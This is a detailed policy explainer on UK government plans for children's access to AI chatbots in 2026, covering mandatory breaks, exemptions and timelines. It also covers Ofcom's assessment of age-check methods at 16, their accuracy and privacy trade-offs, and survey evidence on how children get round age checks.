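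Even during an enforced break, a child locked out of ChatGPT for ten minutes can open Gemini. The break also doesn't change how the chatbot behaves, so a companion that tells a lonely 14-year-old that nobody else understands her can tell her so again afterwards. The government cited no trial of breaks in chatbot conversations, and its four-week experiment with families tested limits on social media.

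The rule for older teenagers is stricter for chatbots than for social media. On social media, 16- and 17-year-olds will get an overnight curfew from midnight to 6am, but they can switch it off. Ministers argued that a forced curfew might be unnecessary and disproportionate, because most people leave protective settings on, and that it would stop teenagers choosing what works for them. Yet they described chatbot breaks as mandatory for everyone under 18, so a 17-year-old could not refuse one even while using a chatbot to study chemistry. The response gives no reason for treating the two differently.

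Requiring breaks also complicates the June decision. A company that must interrupt under-18s has to know which users are under 18, but the government had said it would not age-gate general chatbots. Companies could estimate ages from how people use their accounts, as OpenAI does, or give breaks to everyone who has not proved they are an adult. If they do the latter, many adults will face an age check to use an ordinary assistant without interruption, which the June decision had seemed to spare them.

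### Mental health advice and the option of a ban

The government promised to act on mental health but did not set a rule. It had heard that chatbots might give children inaccurate advice, discourage them from seeking help, or fail to direct them to it. The Mental Health Foundation, a charity, had warned in its submission that unlicensed chatbots are commercial products that, unlike therapy, can be designed to foster dependency.

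The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, can already act against a chatbot that claims to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. This may be useful against a "therapy" app that makes such claims, but it is much less useful against a general assistant, which a teenager may use for the same purpose even if its maker makes no medical claim. In June ministers said they were looking at both kinds of product. In the July response they committed to assessing, with the MHRA and the health department, how well the present system works. The MHRA was also reviewing the regulation of AI in healthcare and expected to respond to recommendations before the end of 2026.

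Ministers said they would consider a full range of options, including banning services that threaten children "where other regulatory and safety mechanisms are insufficient". Of their July announcements about chatbots, this is the closest to the kind of ban Starmer had raised in Putney, but it is much narrower. It concerns particular services that give dangerous advice, does not mention the age of 16, and would apply only if other measures fail. Ministers did not say who would decide that the other measures had failed, or on what evidence.

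The NHS uses some AI tools alongside ordinary care, and the government also wanted children to keep access to effective, trusted support. It left the details to a mental health strategy also due later in 2026.

The rest of the July plan was advice. The government promised material about chatbots on its Kids Online Safety Hub, a website for parents, and changes to the school curriculum. It also pointed to *Keep SMART on AI*, a private initiative involving the NSPCC and several schools, which planned to send teaching resources to schools in the autumn.

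### Which chatbots are exempt

Chatbots "typically used in business or customer service settings" will be exempt. Without this exemption, a shop might have to work out the age of everyone who asked its website about a missing parcel. But many products, such as Microsoft's Copilot, are used both for reports at work and for children's essays at home, and a company would have good reason to describe such a product as a business tool. The government said it would set out the detailed definitions in regulations "in due course". Figueiredo (2026) noted in *UK child-safety plans include mandatory AI chatbot breaks; no VPN ban*, on the day of the announcement, that the definitions and the rules for implementing the plans were still to come.

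Ministers did not announce a similar exemption for educational chatbots. They gave foreign-language practice as an example of a good use for a chatbot with a human persona, at least under supervision. They also quoted the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank, on the value of AI tools built for children. As things stand, a pupil practising French with an educational chatbot would get the same compulsory break as one talking to a companion chatbot. An exemption for tutors would be sensible, but it would give companion companies a reason to add a few lessons to their products and market them as tutors.

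The exemptions and different age limits evidently left some people unsure whether a general ban was coming. On 17 July, two days after the response, officials added three questions about chatbots to the UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026), including "Do these measures mean children will be banned from using AI chatbots?" Under the policy announced in June and July, children will be banned only from the sexual services, though ministers kept an option for mental health that they could use to add others.

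### Objections from both sides

Some organisations thought the package did too little about how chatbots behave. In the consultation, children's and family groups had asked for risk-based duties, which would require companies to look for and reduce the dangers in their own chatbots, and for stronger requirements to make services safe by design. Ministers said in June that they would return to these ideas, but in July they announced breaks instead. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2026) on the June plans, psychiatry researchers welcomed the attention to children's safety but called age limits alone a limited safeguard.

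The government's own evidence supports this criticism. Ministers had accepted that manipulative design puts children at risk, then chose a measure that limits how long a child is exposed to it in one sitting. They replied that children should keep the benefits of AI while the evidence develops, and reserved the right to do more.

They also relied on the Online Safety Act's existing duties, but there is some reason to doubt how much these achieve. At a Lords committee hearing on 3 November, the chair, Baroness Keeley, cited an Ofcom report which found that children were seeing harmful content about as often as before, although the duties to protect them from it had been in force for nine months. Ofcom's survey did not measure private conversations with chatbots, but the finding gives little reason to think the existing duties will be enough there.

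Other critics worried about the burden on companies and adults. techUK had wanted new duties for companion services only, so the breaks on general assistants go further than it asked. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons complained that platforms would have to distinguish between under-16s, 16- and 17-year-olds, and adults, and that the government had offered "little clarity" on how to do this or reconcile it with privacy law. The complaint concerned the whole package, and chatbot companies have a slightly easier task because their rules depend only on whether a user is under 18.

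The government replied that data protection law applies to companies that check ages, and that it had asked Ofcom to prioritise privacy. It expected that many adults would not need a new check because platforms could work out their age in other ways. It also noted that nearly three-quarters of the adults who answered the consultation accepted more frequent checks if this kept children safer. Those respondents were not a representative sample, and people who accept checks in principle may still be reluctant to complete one.

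### What changed under Burnham

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in the summer, and the government reorganised its departments. Online safety moved from Kendall's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), under Lisa Nandy. Ian Murray became the minister for online safety there.

Responsibility for AI went to the Cabinet Office and the business department. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September from Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, is addressed to Kanishka Narayan as minister for AI in both departments. Chatbots for children do not belong clearly to either brief. The new arrangement caused confusion in at least one related area, copyright. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter of 13 October, Dame Caroline Dinenage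 of the culture committee asked Murray which minister was now in charge of it. DCMS has taken the lead on chatbot safety, having published the December consultation on illegal content.

Nandy's first large announcement concerned nude images. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, Nandy (2026) told MPs on 8 September that Apple and Google had made significant commitments but that these did not "meet the scale of this crisis". She promised a new law to make major technology companies build protections into children's devices. Apps that children use would also have to stop them from seeing or sharing nudity. Nandy did not mention chatbots, but a rule for apps could cover a chatbot that generates nude pictures, depending on how ministers write it.

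In November Murray put changes to Ofcom's codes of practice before Parliament. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) describes measures to find previously unidentified child abuse images and ban users who share them. These measures help with material shared on social networks but do little about a chatbot that a child talks to alone.

The new government has not withdrawn the chatbot measures. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated on 18 September, still included a question about how mandatory breaks would work. But the government's autumn announcements were about devices, illegal images and social media.

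### The social media regulations of December 2026

On 8 December ministers laid the first regulations before Parliament. If both Houses approve them, the minimum age for social media accounts would rise to 16 on 26 May 2027, as EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026) reported. Ofcom is due to name the large services involved by 7 May.

According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), the government expects the list to include YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest. The rule applies to platforms that have an infinite feed and let users view other users' content. It also applies to platforms that combine persuasive features, such as visible likes or recommendation algorithms, with prominent ways for users to interact. Messaging apps, educational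 services and music services stay open to children.

None of the named services is a dedicated chatbot. A child using ChatGPT in the ordinary way reads the chatbot's answers rather than other people's posts, so the rule would not apply. Character.AI is a harder case because its users publish characters for others to talk to. Whether the rule covers it would depend on how Ofcom treats those characters and on the site's other features.

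The regulations will still affect some children's access to chatbots. An under-16 who loses a Snapchat account also loses its My AI chatbot, and one who loses an X account can no longer use Grok there. But the social media rule does not appear to cover xAI's separate Grok service. Grok, which started the political row in January, could therefore remain available to a 14-year-old removed from X, subject to the age checks that already apply to pornography.

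DCMS also promised more regulations by May 2027. These would restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s, introduce the default curfews for older teenagers, and stop platforms from offering features such as infinite feeds to people without accounts. The restriction on strangers would apply to every service that allows such contact unless its provider persuaded the government that it could manage the risk. Some campaigners want to place roughly the same burden of proof on companies that offer companion chatbots. The restriction itself is unlikely to cover chatbots, because in June the government defined the danger as contact from unknown users, and an AI character is not a user.

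### When the chatbot rules are due

Ministers have not said when the chatbot measures will take effect. In June they said they intended to lay further regulations within 12 months of the progress statement, which would mean by 15 June 2027. In July they promised to do so within a year of the response, which moved the limit to mid-July 2027. Neither document sets a separate deadline for chatbots, and the regulations that DCMS promised by May 2027 do not include the chatbot measures. July 2027 is therefore the best available guide to when Parliament might see rules on sexual chatbots and breaks. That date is a political promise, because the deadline in the schools Act covers only the first regulations.

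Companies would then need time to prepare. The social media rules allow about five and a half months between reaching Parliament and taking effect. If ministers laid the chatbot rules in mid-July 2027 and allowed the same interval, the rules would not affect children until around the end of that year, nearly two years after Starmer's visit to Putney.

The consultation that DCMS opened on 8 December has a separate timetable, with regulations due during 2027. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the consultation concerns illegal content for users of all ages and extends to coding tools. The regulations could make chatbots safer for children, but they would not decide whether a child may use a chatbot or when it must give the child a break.

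## How can a chatbot check that a user is 16?

A chatbot company can check whether a user is 16 by asking for photo ID, a bank's confirmation, a digital ID or a face scan. Ofcom considers all four methods capable of checking age effectively. The first three usually rely on records that some 16- and 17-year-olds don't have, and face scans are often wrong by a year or more. Chatbot companies also guess ages from how people use their accounts, but Ofcom doesn't accept this method for deciding whom to let in.

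An age limit of 16 means that everyone aged 16 or over has to prove their age. This is hardest for 16- and 17-year-olds, because they have had less time than adults to collect documents and cards.

### Ofcom's assessment of checks at 16

In June 2026 DSIT asked Ofcom what "highly effective age assurance", the Online Safety Act's standard for age checks, would look like for an age limit of 16, and which new methods were emerging. Ofcom judges a method by its accuracy in tests, robustness in real conditions, reliability and fairness to different groups. The request concerned social media, but ministers would probably apply the same standard to an age limit for chatbots.

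Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), published on 29 October, approves photo ID matching, digital ID services, bank checks and facial age estimation. Ofcom accepts seven methods for checks at 18, according to VPNLab.io's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026). The other three are credit card, mobile network and email checks, which can only show that somebody is 18, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *UK social media ban*. Adults could still use them to pass a check at 16. Ofcom rejected parental consent, contract terms and asking users their age.

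Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*, written for pornography services, says children must not "normally" be able to encounter the material, so the legal standard doesn't require age checks to be perfect. Some companion chatbots already have to meet that standard.

The chatbot rules that ministers chose in June and July depend on whether a user is 18, so companies could use all seven methods to enforce them. A 17-year-old with no documents would correctly get the children's version. Under a ban on under-16s, the same 17-year-old would be entitled to use the chatbot but might have no way to prove their age.

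| Method | What the user gives | Who sees it | Does it work at 16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo ID with face match | A picture of the document and a live picture of the face | Usually a specialist company | Yes, for those with a document |
| Bank record | Permission to share the bank's record of their age | The bank and a go-between | Yes, for those with an account |
| Credit card | Card details | Payment company and card issuer | No, it shows only that the user is 18 |
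| Mobile operator record | A phone number | The operator and a go-between | No, it shows only that the user is 18 |
| Email check | An email address | A specialist company | No, it shows only that the user is 18 |
| Facial age estimation | A picture of the face | A specialist company, or only the user's phone | Only with a second check for users near the limit |
| Age inference | Account history and behaviour, perhaps conversations | The chatbot company | Not as an entry check |
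| App store or device signal | Nothing new, if the device already holds an age | Apple, Google or Microsoft | Not on Ofcom's list |
| Digital ID or reusable token | Proof of age once, then a yes or no | The issuer, at the start | Yes, if the first check was sound |

### Documents, banks and phone companies

In a photo ID check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a live picture of their face. Software looks for signs of forgery, reads the date of birth and compares the two faces. Most online companies hire a specialist, such as Yoti or Persona, to do this. The specialist sees the user's name, face, date of birth and document number, but the chatbot company needs to know only whether the user is at least 16.

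The check can fail if the document is forged or belongs to somebody else. It can also reject an honest user. A British child's passport lasts five years, so a 16-year-old may have to match a photograph taken at 11.

Ofcom estimates that about 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence, according to Love Ballymena's *UK social media ban* (2026). That is about 9 per cent of the roughly 1.6 million people of those ages in the UK. The same article says that 94 per cent of everyone aged 16 and over has one or the other. Stanciuc wrongly applies the 94 per cent to 16- and 17-year-olds alone, which would leave fewer than 100,000 of them without either document.

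Most 16-year-olds without ID could get some. Teenagers can apply for a provisional driving licence from the age of 15 years and nine months, though they have to pay for it. Slashdot's *UK Social Media Ban May Lock Out More Than 100,000 Teens* (2026), which quotes the Guardian, also mentions the Young Scot card as a form of digital ID that Ofcom would accept, but that card is only for young people living in Scotland.

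A check through the user's bank is less intrusive. The user chooses their bank, logs in and agrees to let it share what it knows about their age. The chatbot company doesn't need to see the account, the balance or the date of birth. About 90 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds have a bank account, so this could help many who don't have a passport.

The number of teenagers a bank check helps depends on how many of those without a document also lack a bank account. If having an account were unrelated to having a document, about 15,000 would have neither. If everyone without a document also lacked an account, all 150,000 would have neither. The published figures don't show the actual number, but it is probably well above 15,000 because banks usually ask for identification before opening an account.

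The Guardian quotes Ofcom as calling official ID a "backstop" for other methods. Stanciuc's report that all four of Ofcom's methods need some form of photo ID is a little too strong, because bank checks don't themselves require a document. Ofcom's list also doesn't require a company to offer every method. If a chatbot accepts only photo ID and face scans, a 16-year-old without a passport can't use a bank account to prove their age.

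The three adult methods can't confirm that a user is 16 because they look for signs that the user is an adult. British lenders can't give credit cards to under-18s, so a valid card is good evidence that its holder is an adult. A debit card is much weaker evidence, because many banks issue them to 11-year-olds. Mobile operators block adult sites on a phone line until the customer proves they are 18, and the age check detects whether the block is still there. It can mistake a child for an adult if a parent has removed the block. An email check looks for signs of adult life, such as energy bills sent to the same address, but few 16-year-olds pay energy bills.

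### Facial age estimation

In facial age estimation, the user submits a picture of their face and software estimates their age from it. The software is trained on many faces of known age to find patterns that go with being older or younger. It doesn't need to identify the person, and unlike a photo ID check, it doesn't compare the face with another picture. The company can delete the picture afterwards, or run the software on the user's own phone so that the picture never leaves it.

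The Online Safety Act already requires age checks that test whether users are 18. Many adults look much older than 18, but hardly anyone aged 16 or 17 looks much older than 16.

Ofcom accepts that facial age estimates can be wrong by several years for people around 16. It recommends a "challenge age", modelled on the Challenge 25 policy in shops that sell alcohol. The company sets the challenge age above the legal limit and sends anyone who appears younger than it to a second check. A higher challenge age stops more children, but it also sends more people who are old enough to a second check, such as a passport check.

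As an illustration, suppose an age-estimation system is right on average and its errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of two years. With the threshold set at 16, the system would pass about 31 per cent of users aged exactly 15, because it would overestimate their age by at least one year, or half a standard deviation. Because the errors are symmetric, it would also refuse about 31 per cent of users aged exactly 17.

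If the company raises the minimum estimated age to 18, a 15-year-old gets through only if the system overestimates their age by at least three years, or one and a half standard deviations. That happens to about 7 per cent of 15-year-olds. But the system also refuses about 69 per cent of 17-year-olds, who are legally old enough to use the chatbot.

Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline* reports that Yoti's age estimates for 13- to 17-year-olds were wrong by 1.1 years on average in the company's own tests, published in July 2025. This figure is the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors whether too high or too low. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on the true age, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times as large, or about 1.4 years.

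| Standard deviation | Pass mark | Share of users aged exactly 15 who pass | Share of users aged exactly 17 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 years | 18 | 7% | 69% |
| 1.4 years (from Yoti's figure) | 16 | 23% | 23% |
| 1.4 years (from Yoti's figure) | 18 | 1.5% | 77% |

With a pass mark of 18, the more accurate system refuses more 17-year-olds because it more often correctly estimates that they are under 18. A company could use the extra accuracy to lower the pass mark. With Yoti's figure, a mark of about 17 would let through the same 7 per cent of 15-year-olds as before, but would still refuse roughly half of 17-year-olds.

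On the same assumptions, a pass mark of 18 would also send some adults to a second check, including about 22 per cent of 20-year-olds. This estimate uses Yoti's mean error of 2.1 years for people aged 18 to 24, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 years.

These calculations are only a guide, because Yoti sells the technology and tested it itself, and real errors don't follow a perfect bell curve. A 15-year-old who looks 18 tends to look 18 in every scan, so repeating the scan doesn't give an independent result. The calculations also assume that everyone is scanned on their birthday, but a camera can't distinguish someone two weeks short of 16 from someone who has just turned 16.

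Australia's government hired a British company, the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), to run a more independent trial of more than 60 technologies from 48 providers. The final report, published in September 2025, concluded that age checks could be private, robust and effective, but that no single method suited every service. The results for face scans were less encouraging for a limit of 16. ABC News reported from the early findings that scans of schoolchildren came within 18 months of the right age in 85 per cent of cases. The trial therefore treated people within two or three years of the limit as possibly needing another check, which includes most of the teenagers a ban at 16 targets.

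These figures are hard to compare because companies test on different faces and report different kinds of error. The Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom commissioned ACCS's *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies* to find out whether there was a workable way to measure accuracy across different services. Without a common test, a chatbot company has to choose between suppliers largely on the suppliers' own numbers.

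### Differences by sex and skin tone

A system that estimates age accurately on average can still work badly for some groups. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six systems that estimate age from faces on millions of official photographs, and found that errors were almost always larger for women and girls than for men and boys. The institute also grouped people by where they were born, which is only a rough substitute for skin tone.

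The Australian trial found lower accuracy for female and non-white users close to the age limit, but Yoti's own papers have reported almost no difference by sex or skin tone in how often its system recognised 13- to 17-year-olds as under 25. Both findings can be true because placing a 15-year-old below 25 is easy, and a system could do it equally well for everyone but still make more mistakes for some groups around 16.

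Small differences between groups matter near the age limit. For example, if a system with Yoti's accuracy and a pass mark of 16 judged one group of teenagers half a year too old on average, about 36 per cent of the 15-year-olds in that group would pass, compared with 23 per cent of other 15-year-olds. If it judged the group too young instead, more of its 16- and 17-year-olds would have to find a document. An Ofcom test of fairness for a limit of 16 ought to use error rates at 15, 16 and 17 for each group, because an overall average can't show these differences.

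### Guessing age from behaviour

With age inference, a company estimates whether a user is a child from what it already knows, such as when they are online, which accounts they follow and what they type. Wiggin's *Age assurance Ofcom publishes report* describes a common version on social media, in which the service asks users their age, then runs a model to find those who probably lied.

Ofcom says inferring age from behaviour can't be highly effective and has told companies to replace it or add something better. It objects partly because a model needs behaviour to analyse, so a child may have used the service for days or weeks before the model can estimate their age. CMS's *The UK social media ban for children* reports that Ofcom, in its first response to the June plans, said Australian experience did not yet show that inference could enforce a limit of 16 effectively while protecting privacy.

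According to VPNLab.io, Ofcom sees a use for age inference after the entry check, to find under-16s who have got through. If a face scan let through 7 per cent of 15-year-olds and inference later found half of those, 3.5 per cent would remain. The gain would be smaller if children who look older also act older, which seems likely.

Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) says that age checks work "when implemented properly", but its early findings come from pornography, social media and dating services. These services differ from chatbots in ways that affect almost every method of checking age.

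### Phones, app stores and reusable tokens

Each service runs the checks described so far separately, so a teenager who uses five chatbots might have to prove their age five times. The alternative is to check age once, on the user's phone or with a trusted company, and let each chatbot service use the result.

Apple, Google and Microsoft have built tools that let an app ask the device for the user's age range. The app learns only that range, such as 16 or 17. James Baker (2026), of the Open Rights Group, noted that Ofcom's October list omitted these tools and argued that they deserved consideration, because someone who has already proved their age to Apple or Google shares less data by reusing the result than by giving data to another company.

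The weak point in Baker's argument is the phrase "already proved". In a separate report published on the same day, Ofcom found that app stores mostly rely on the age that users type in themselves, according to VPNLab.io. An app that trusts an age signal of this kind is still relying on what the child claimed. Baker's argument holds for accounts that have had a proper age check, and Ofcom's caution is reasonable for the rest. If the signal also recorded how the company had established the user's age, chatbots could tell which accounts had been properly checked.

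Ofcom may still accept device signals. Its *Part 3 guidance on highly effective age assurance* describes the list of methods for checks at 18 as non-exhaustive, so a company can use another method if it meets the criteria. Ofcom's July *Report on the use of age assurance* raises the question of what app stores, operating systems and search engines should do. But app stores are outside the Online Safety Act, and an app store check wouldn't cover a child who opens a chatbot in a web browser.

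Reusable tokens work similarly but don't depend on the phone's maker. The user proves their age once to an issuer, by any of the stronger methods, and the issuer puts a digitally signed statement on the phone, such as "over 16". When a chatbot requests proof of age, the phone sends the statement, and the chatbot can check the signature without contacting the issuer. In the best designs, the chatbot doesn't receive the user's name and the issuer doesn't learn which chatbot they used. The digital ID services that Ofcom accepts also let users prove their age once and reuse the proof, though not all of them keep this much private.

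A token for "over 16" never stops being true, but it is only as reliable as the first age check. It shows that the phone belongs to somebody over 16, but not that the owner is the one using it, unless the phone requires a face or fingerprint scan each time. Because a chatbot can work without identifying its users, a token is probably the best of these methods, provided that enough teenagers can get one.

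### What is different about chatbots

Social networks almost always require an account for regular use, but some chatbots don't. People can ask ChatGPT a question without logging in, and Google shows AI answers to anyone who searches. When a visitor has no account, the company has no history from which to estimate their age and no profile in which to record that they passed a check. It could ask for proof on every visit, store the result in the browser, or require an account. Requiring an account is simplest for the company, but it would end anonymous use for adults as well.

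A company could also give the children's version to everyone who isn't logged in. That would suit the rules ministers have chosen, because visitors could still use the chatbot, with breaks and without sexual features. It wouldn't work under a ban, because there would be no children's version to offer.

Existing users' ages are harder to confirm on a chatbot than on an older social media service. Jackson (2026) reports in *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s* that, according to Ofcom, "some users" of existing social media accounts may not need a new check if the service already has reliable information about their age. The age of the account can be enough. Somebody who joined Facebook in 2008 is certainly over 16 now, whatever birthday they entered. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so its oldest accounts are at most four years old, and a child who opened one at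 9 would now be 13 at most.

When a chatbot is built into another product, it is unclear who should check the user's age. Snapchat will have to check its users under the social media rules, and its My AI chatbot could rely on the result. But those rules leave messaging apps open to children, so a chatbot inside one would have no existing check at 16 to rely on. Many smaller companies also build companion apps on a model they rent from a larger firm. The larger firm sees the messages but may know nothing about the person who wrote them. The smaller company deals with the customer directly, but may have only a few employees, perhaps five, to handle age checks.

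Ministers would need to say which company is responsible. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, urged the government in his June *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott* to be as specific as possible about which services its restrictions would and wouldn't cover. He was writing about social media, where the government could name the services it had in mind, and that clarity is even more necessary in a rule for chatbots.

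Chatbot companies have one advantage in checking age, which is that users' conversations contain clues. A user who mentions Year 10, a form tutor and a mock exam is probably about 15. Anthropic, which requires users of its Claude chatbot to be adults, looks for people who say they are under 18, and said in December 2025 that it was developing a system to detect subtler signs. But teachers and parents also write about Year 10, and a 15-year-old may ask about mortgages for a maths lesson. Children who want adult features can also learn quite quickly not to mention school.

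The best-known system is OpenAI's model for deciding which ChatGPT accounts get its protections for under-18s. OpenAI says the model uses the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active and how they use the chatbot over time. When the company isn't confident about a user's age, it applies the protections. Adults it misjudges can confirm their age with a selfie through Persona, so the system still uses face scans as a second stage.

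The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. That error rate may have fallen since. It is also of little use without the share of adults the system classes as children, because a company can always catch more children by wrongly restricting more adults.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 and that the system wrongly flags 5 per cent of adults. With a 12 per cent miss rate, it would identify 88 children and miss 12. It would also restrict 45 adults, about a third of everyone restricted. This may be tolerable for teenage protections, since the adults keep most of the service and can appeal. If flagged users lost ChatGPT altogether, far more adults would have to prove their age.

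OpenAI's model also uses a threshold of 18. It would probably be less accurate at 16, because 15- and 16-year-olds can be in the same class, do the same homework and stay up equally late. Unless OpenAI published accuracy figures for those ages, Ofcom would have little reason to trust the system to enforce a limit of 16.

Character.AI uses both its own age model and tools from outside companies, including Persona. It announced these checks when it stopped open-ended chats for under-18s. This combination is close to the layered approach Ofcom favours, though Ofcom would put the stronger check first.

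### The privacy costs

Jackson writes that many adults dislike having to give biometric or financial data to age-check companies that are "often unknown, unfamiliar and unregulated". "Unregulated" is an overstatement, since data protection law applies to these companies as it does to any other. But chatbot users don't choose the company that examines their passport, and may never have heard of it.

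A breach involving the chat service Discord illustrates the worry about leaks. In October 2025 the company announced that attackers had got into the systems of a customer service contractor and may have obtained pictures of the identity documents of about 70,000 users, including people who had appealed against a decision about their age. A service can use an unintrusive first check and still build up a store of identity documents through appeals from people whose age it got wrong.

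Companies reply that they don't need to keep the pictures. A specialist can delete a face scan once it has an answer, and a token means users don't have to send a document to each service. According to VPNLab.io, Ofcom took advice on privacy from the Information Commissioner's Office and concluded that companies can use all four methods lawfully. A good system can work this way, but users can't see whether a particular company has deleted anything, so outside inspection matters.

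The Australian trial found that some providers kept more personal information than they needed, in case regulators or the police later asked for it. These providers lacked clear instructions and weren't necessarily acting in bad faith. British regulations could set clear rules, requiring companies to delete the data promptly and use it only to check ages.

For chatbots, the more serious risk is linking a person's name to what they have typed, since people ask about debts, symptoms and marriages. A paying customer has usually given the company a name and card number already, so the company learns little more from a separate age check. But a check that ties someone without an account to a document could end their anonymity. A yes-or-no token would avoid most of this risk, unlike a passport sent directly to the chatbot company.

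Age inference may involve the most surveillance of any method, even though it doesn't require users to show ID. The company has to analyse every user's behaviour to find the children, and it may want to examine their conversations to do this well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that the company might also ask for ID in some cases or countries, which he called "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff".

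Whether an age check is justified depends on what it protects children from. An adult who wants a chatbot to produce pornography can reasonably be asked to prove their age, as they would be on a pornography site. Asking every adult for ID before they can get help with a spreadsheet is much harder to justify, and a ban on all chatbots for under-16s would come close to requiring that. Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told the BBC that companies must preserve privacy but that "it's on you to put in place what you think works". A company could therefore choose a token, an on-device scan or whatever is cheapest, and users would have to accept that choice or go without the chatbot.

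## How do children get round age checks?

Most children who get round an age check do it by pretending to be older, usually with a false date of birth. Others borrow an account or an identity document, or pick a service that doesn't check. Far fewer use a VPN, although the political argument has mostly been about VPNs. In the most detailed British survey, 39 per cent of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had got round an age check at least once, but that figure includes those who got round tick boxes and other checks that Ofcom doesn't accept as effective.

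### The government's survey

DSIT commissioned BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) and published it on 14 July, the day before the government responded to the consultation. BMG surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 through online panels between 18 and 29 May, and 2,029 of them formed a nationally representative sample. BMG added the other 270, all recent VPN users, to study that group in more detail, and weighted them so that they didn't inflate the national figures. A parent usually answered some questions before handing the device to the child, but 217 of the 16- and 17-year-olds took the survey directly.

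Another 14 per cent had tried and failed, in addition to the 39 per cent who had succeeded. The share who succeeded rose from 28 per cent among 11- and 12-year-olds to 43 per cent among 13- to 15-year-olds, and was no higher among 16- and 17-year-olds. A child counts towards the 39 per cent whether they once entered a false birth year on a games site or fooled a face scan.

BMG asked these children which of three broad routes they had used, and they could choose more than one. It also asked them to explain in their own words what they had done, but many declined. Junade Ali of the Institution of Engineering and Technology took counts of those answers from the published tables for the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report on children's circumvention behaviours online*, a collection of comments for journalists.

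| Route | Share of children who had got round a check | Share of all children |
|---|---|---|
| Pretended to be someone else | 63% | 24% |
| Used settings or tools that change apparent location | 27% | 10% |
| Some other method | 22% | 8% |
| *In their own words:* a false or older date of birth | 34% (301 of 890) | 13% |
| *In their own words:* a VPN | 10% (93 of 890) | 4% |

The 45 per cent figure for false birth dates in BMG's summary covers only the children who had pretended to be someone else. Among all the children who had got round a check, the figure is about a third, though the true share is probably higher because so many left the question blank. Of those who had pretended to be someone else, 11 per cent had used a parent's or relative's identity details, 5 per cent another person's, and 6 per cent an altered image or a disguise.

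The VPN figure is less certain because BMG avoided the word "VPN" when it asked about bypassing checks, to avoid teaching 11-year-olds a method. It asked instead about tools that change a user's apparent location. Of the children who chose that answer and explained it, 60 per cent named a VPN and 17 per cent had changed the region settings on a device or app. Probably between 4 and 10 per cent of all children have therefore used a VPN to get past a check.

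The survey doesn't show how often children get round strong checks, such as face scans or requests for ID. Only 45 per cent of all children had encountered one. The figure was 60 per cent among children who had got round a check of any kind, but BMG doesn't report which check that was. Among children who had encountered each method, 86 per cent thought uploading ID was effective and 73 per cent thought face scans were, compared with 50 per cent for entering a date of birth.

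Just over half of the children said they had deliberately chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check or an easy one. BMG warns that some may have been thinking of services that didn't need a check, and the most common choice, online games, fits that explanation. This finding may still matter more for policy than the 39 per cent, because a better check on one service doesn't affect a child who uses another instead.

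### Help from friends and parents

Children mostly learn to get round checks from one another. Of the children who had got round checks, 59 per cent learned how from friends or others their own age, according to the main text of the BMG report, though its summary gives 50 per cent. A fifth worked it out for themselves, and 10 per cent learned from a parent.

Only 4 per cent of all children said a parent had actively helped them past a check. Parents are much more involved with VPNs. Of the children who had used one, 22 per cent had a parent's help setting it up, and 43 per cent of current users said a parent paid for it. A parent may install a VPN for another reason, such as protecting the family on hotel Wi-Fi, and a child may later find that it also gets past age checks.

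A quarter of parents knew that their child had got past a check. In another 14 per cent of families, the child had done so without the parent knowing. Children who had bypassed checks most often chose better checks (44 per cent), the threat of a permanent ban from the service (40 per cent) and a message to their parents (39 per cent) as things that would put them off, while one in eight said nothing would.

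### Bypassing and harmful content

Of the children who had got round a check, 51 per cent said they had seen harmful content afterwards (20 per cent of all children). The link was strongest for explicit sexual material. Among those who had bypassed a check and seen such material in the previous three months, 35 per cent had seen it only after bypassing, and 45 per cent had seen it both after bypassing and without doing so. For hateful content, just 13 per cent had seen it only after bypassing. Children mostly came across violent and hateful posts while scrolling through services they were already using.

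A child who wants to see pornography has a reason to get round a check, so the link doesn't prove that bypassing the check caused the exposure. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, made the same point about VPNs, which children who look for restricted material are more likely to get. Ekaterina Hertog of the Oxford Internet Institute noted that a survey like this can only describe what children report.

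BMG says that 67 per cent of VPN users who had bypassed a check saw harmful content afterwards, compared with 43 per cent of bypassers who had never used a VPN. Ali found that the first group includes anyone who had a VPN and got past a check by any means, such as giving a false birthday. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a child uses a VPN to get past a check.

He also found what looks like a plain mistake. BMG reports that 15 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds use a VPN although their parent reported none in the household, compared with 9 per cent of all children. It concludes that independent use is especially common among older teenagers. But the 15 per cent includes the teenagers who took the survey directly, whose parents had no chance to report a VPN. Among those whose parents did answer, the figure was 9.3 per cent, almost the same as for all children.

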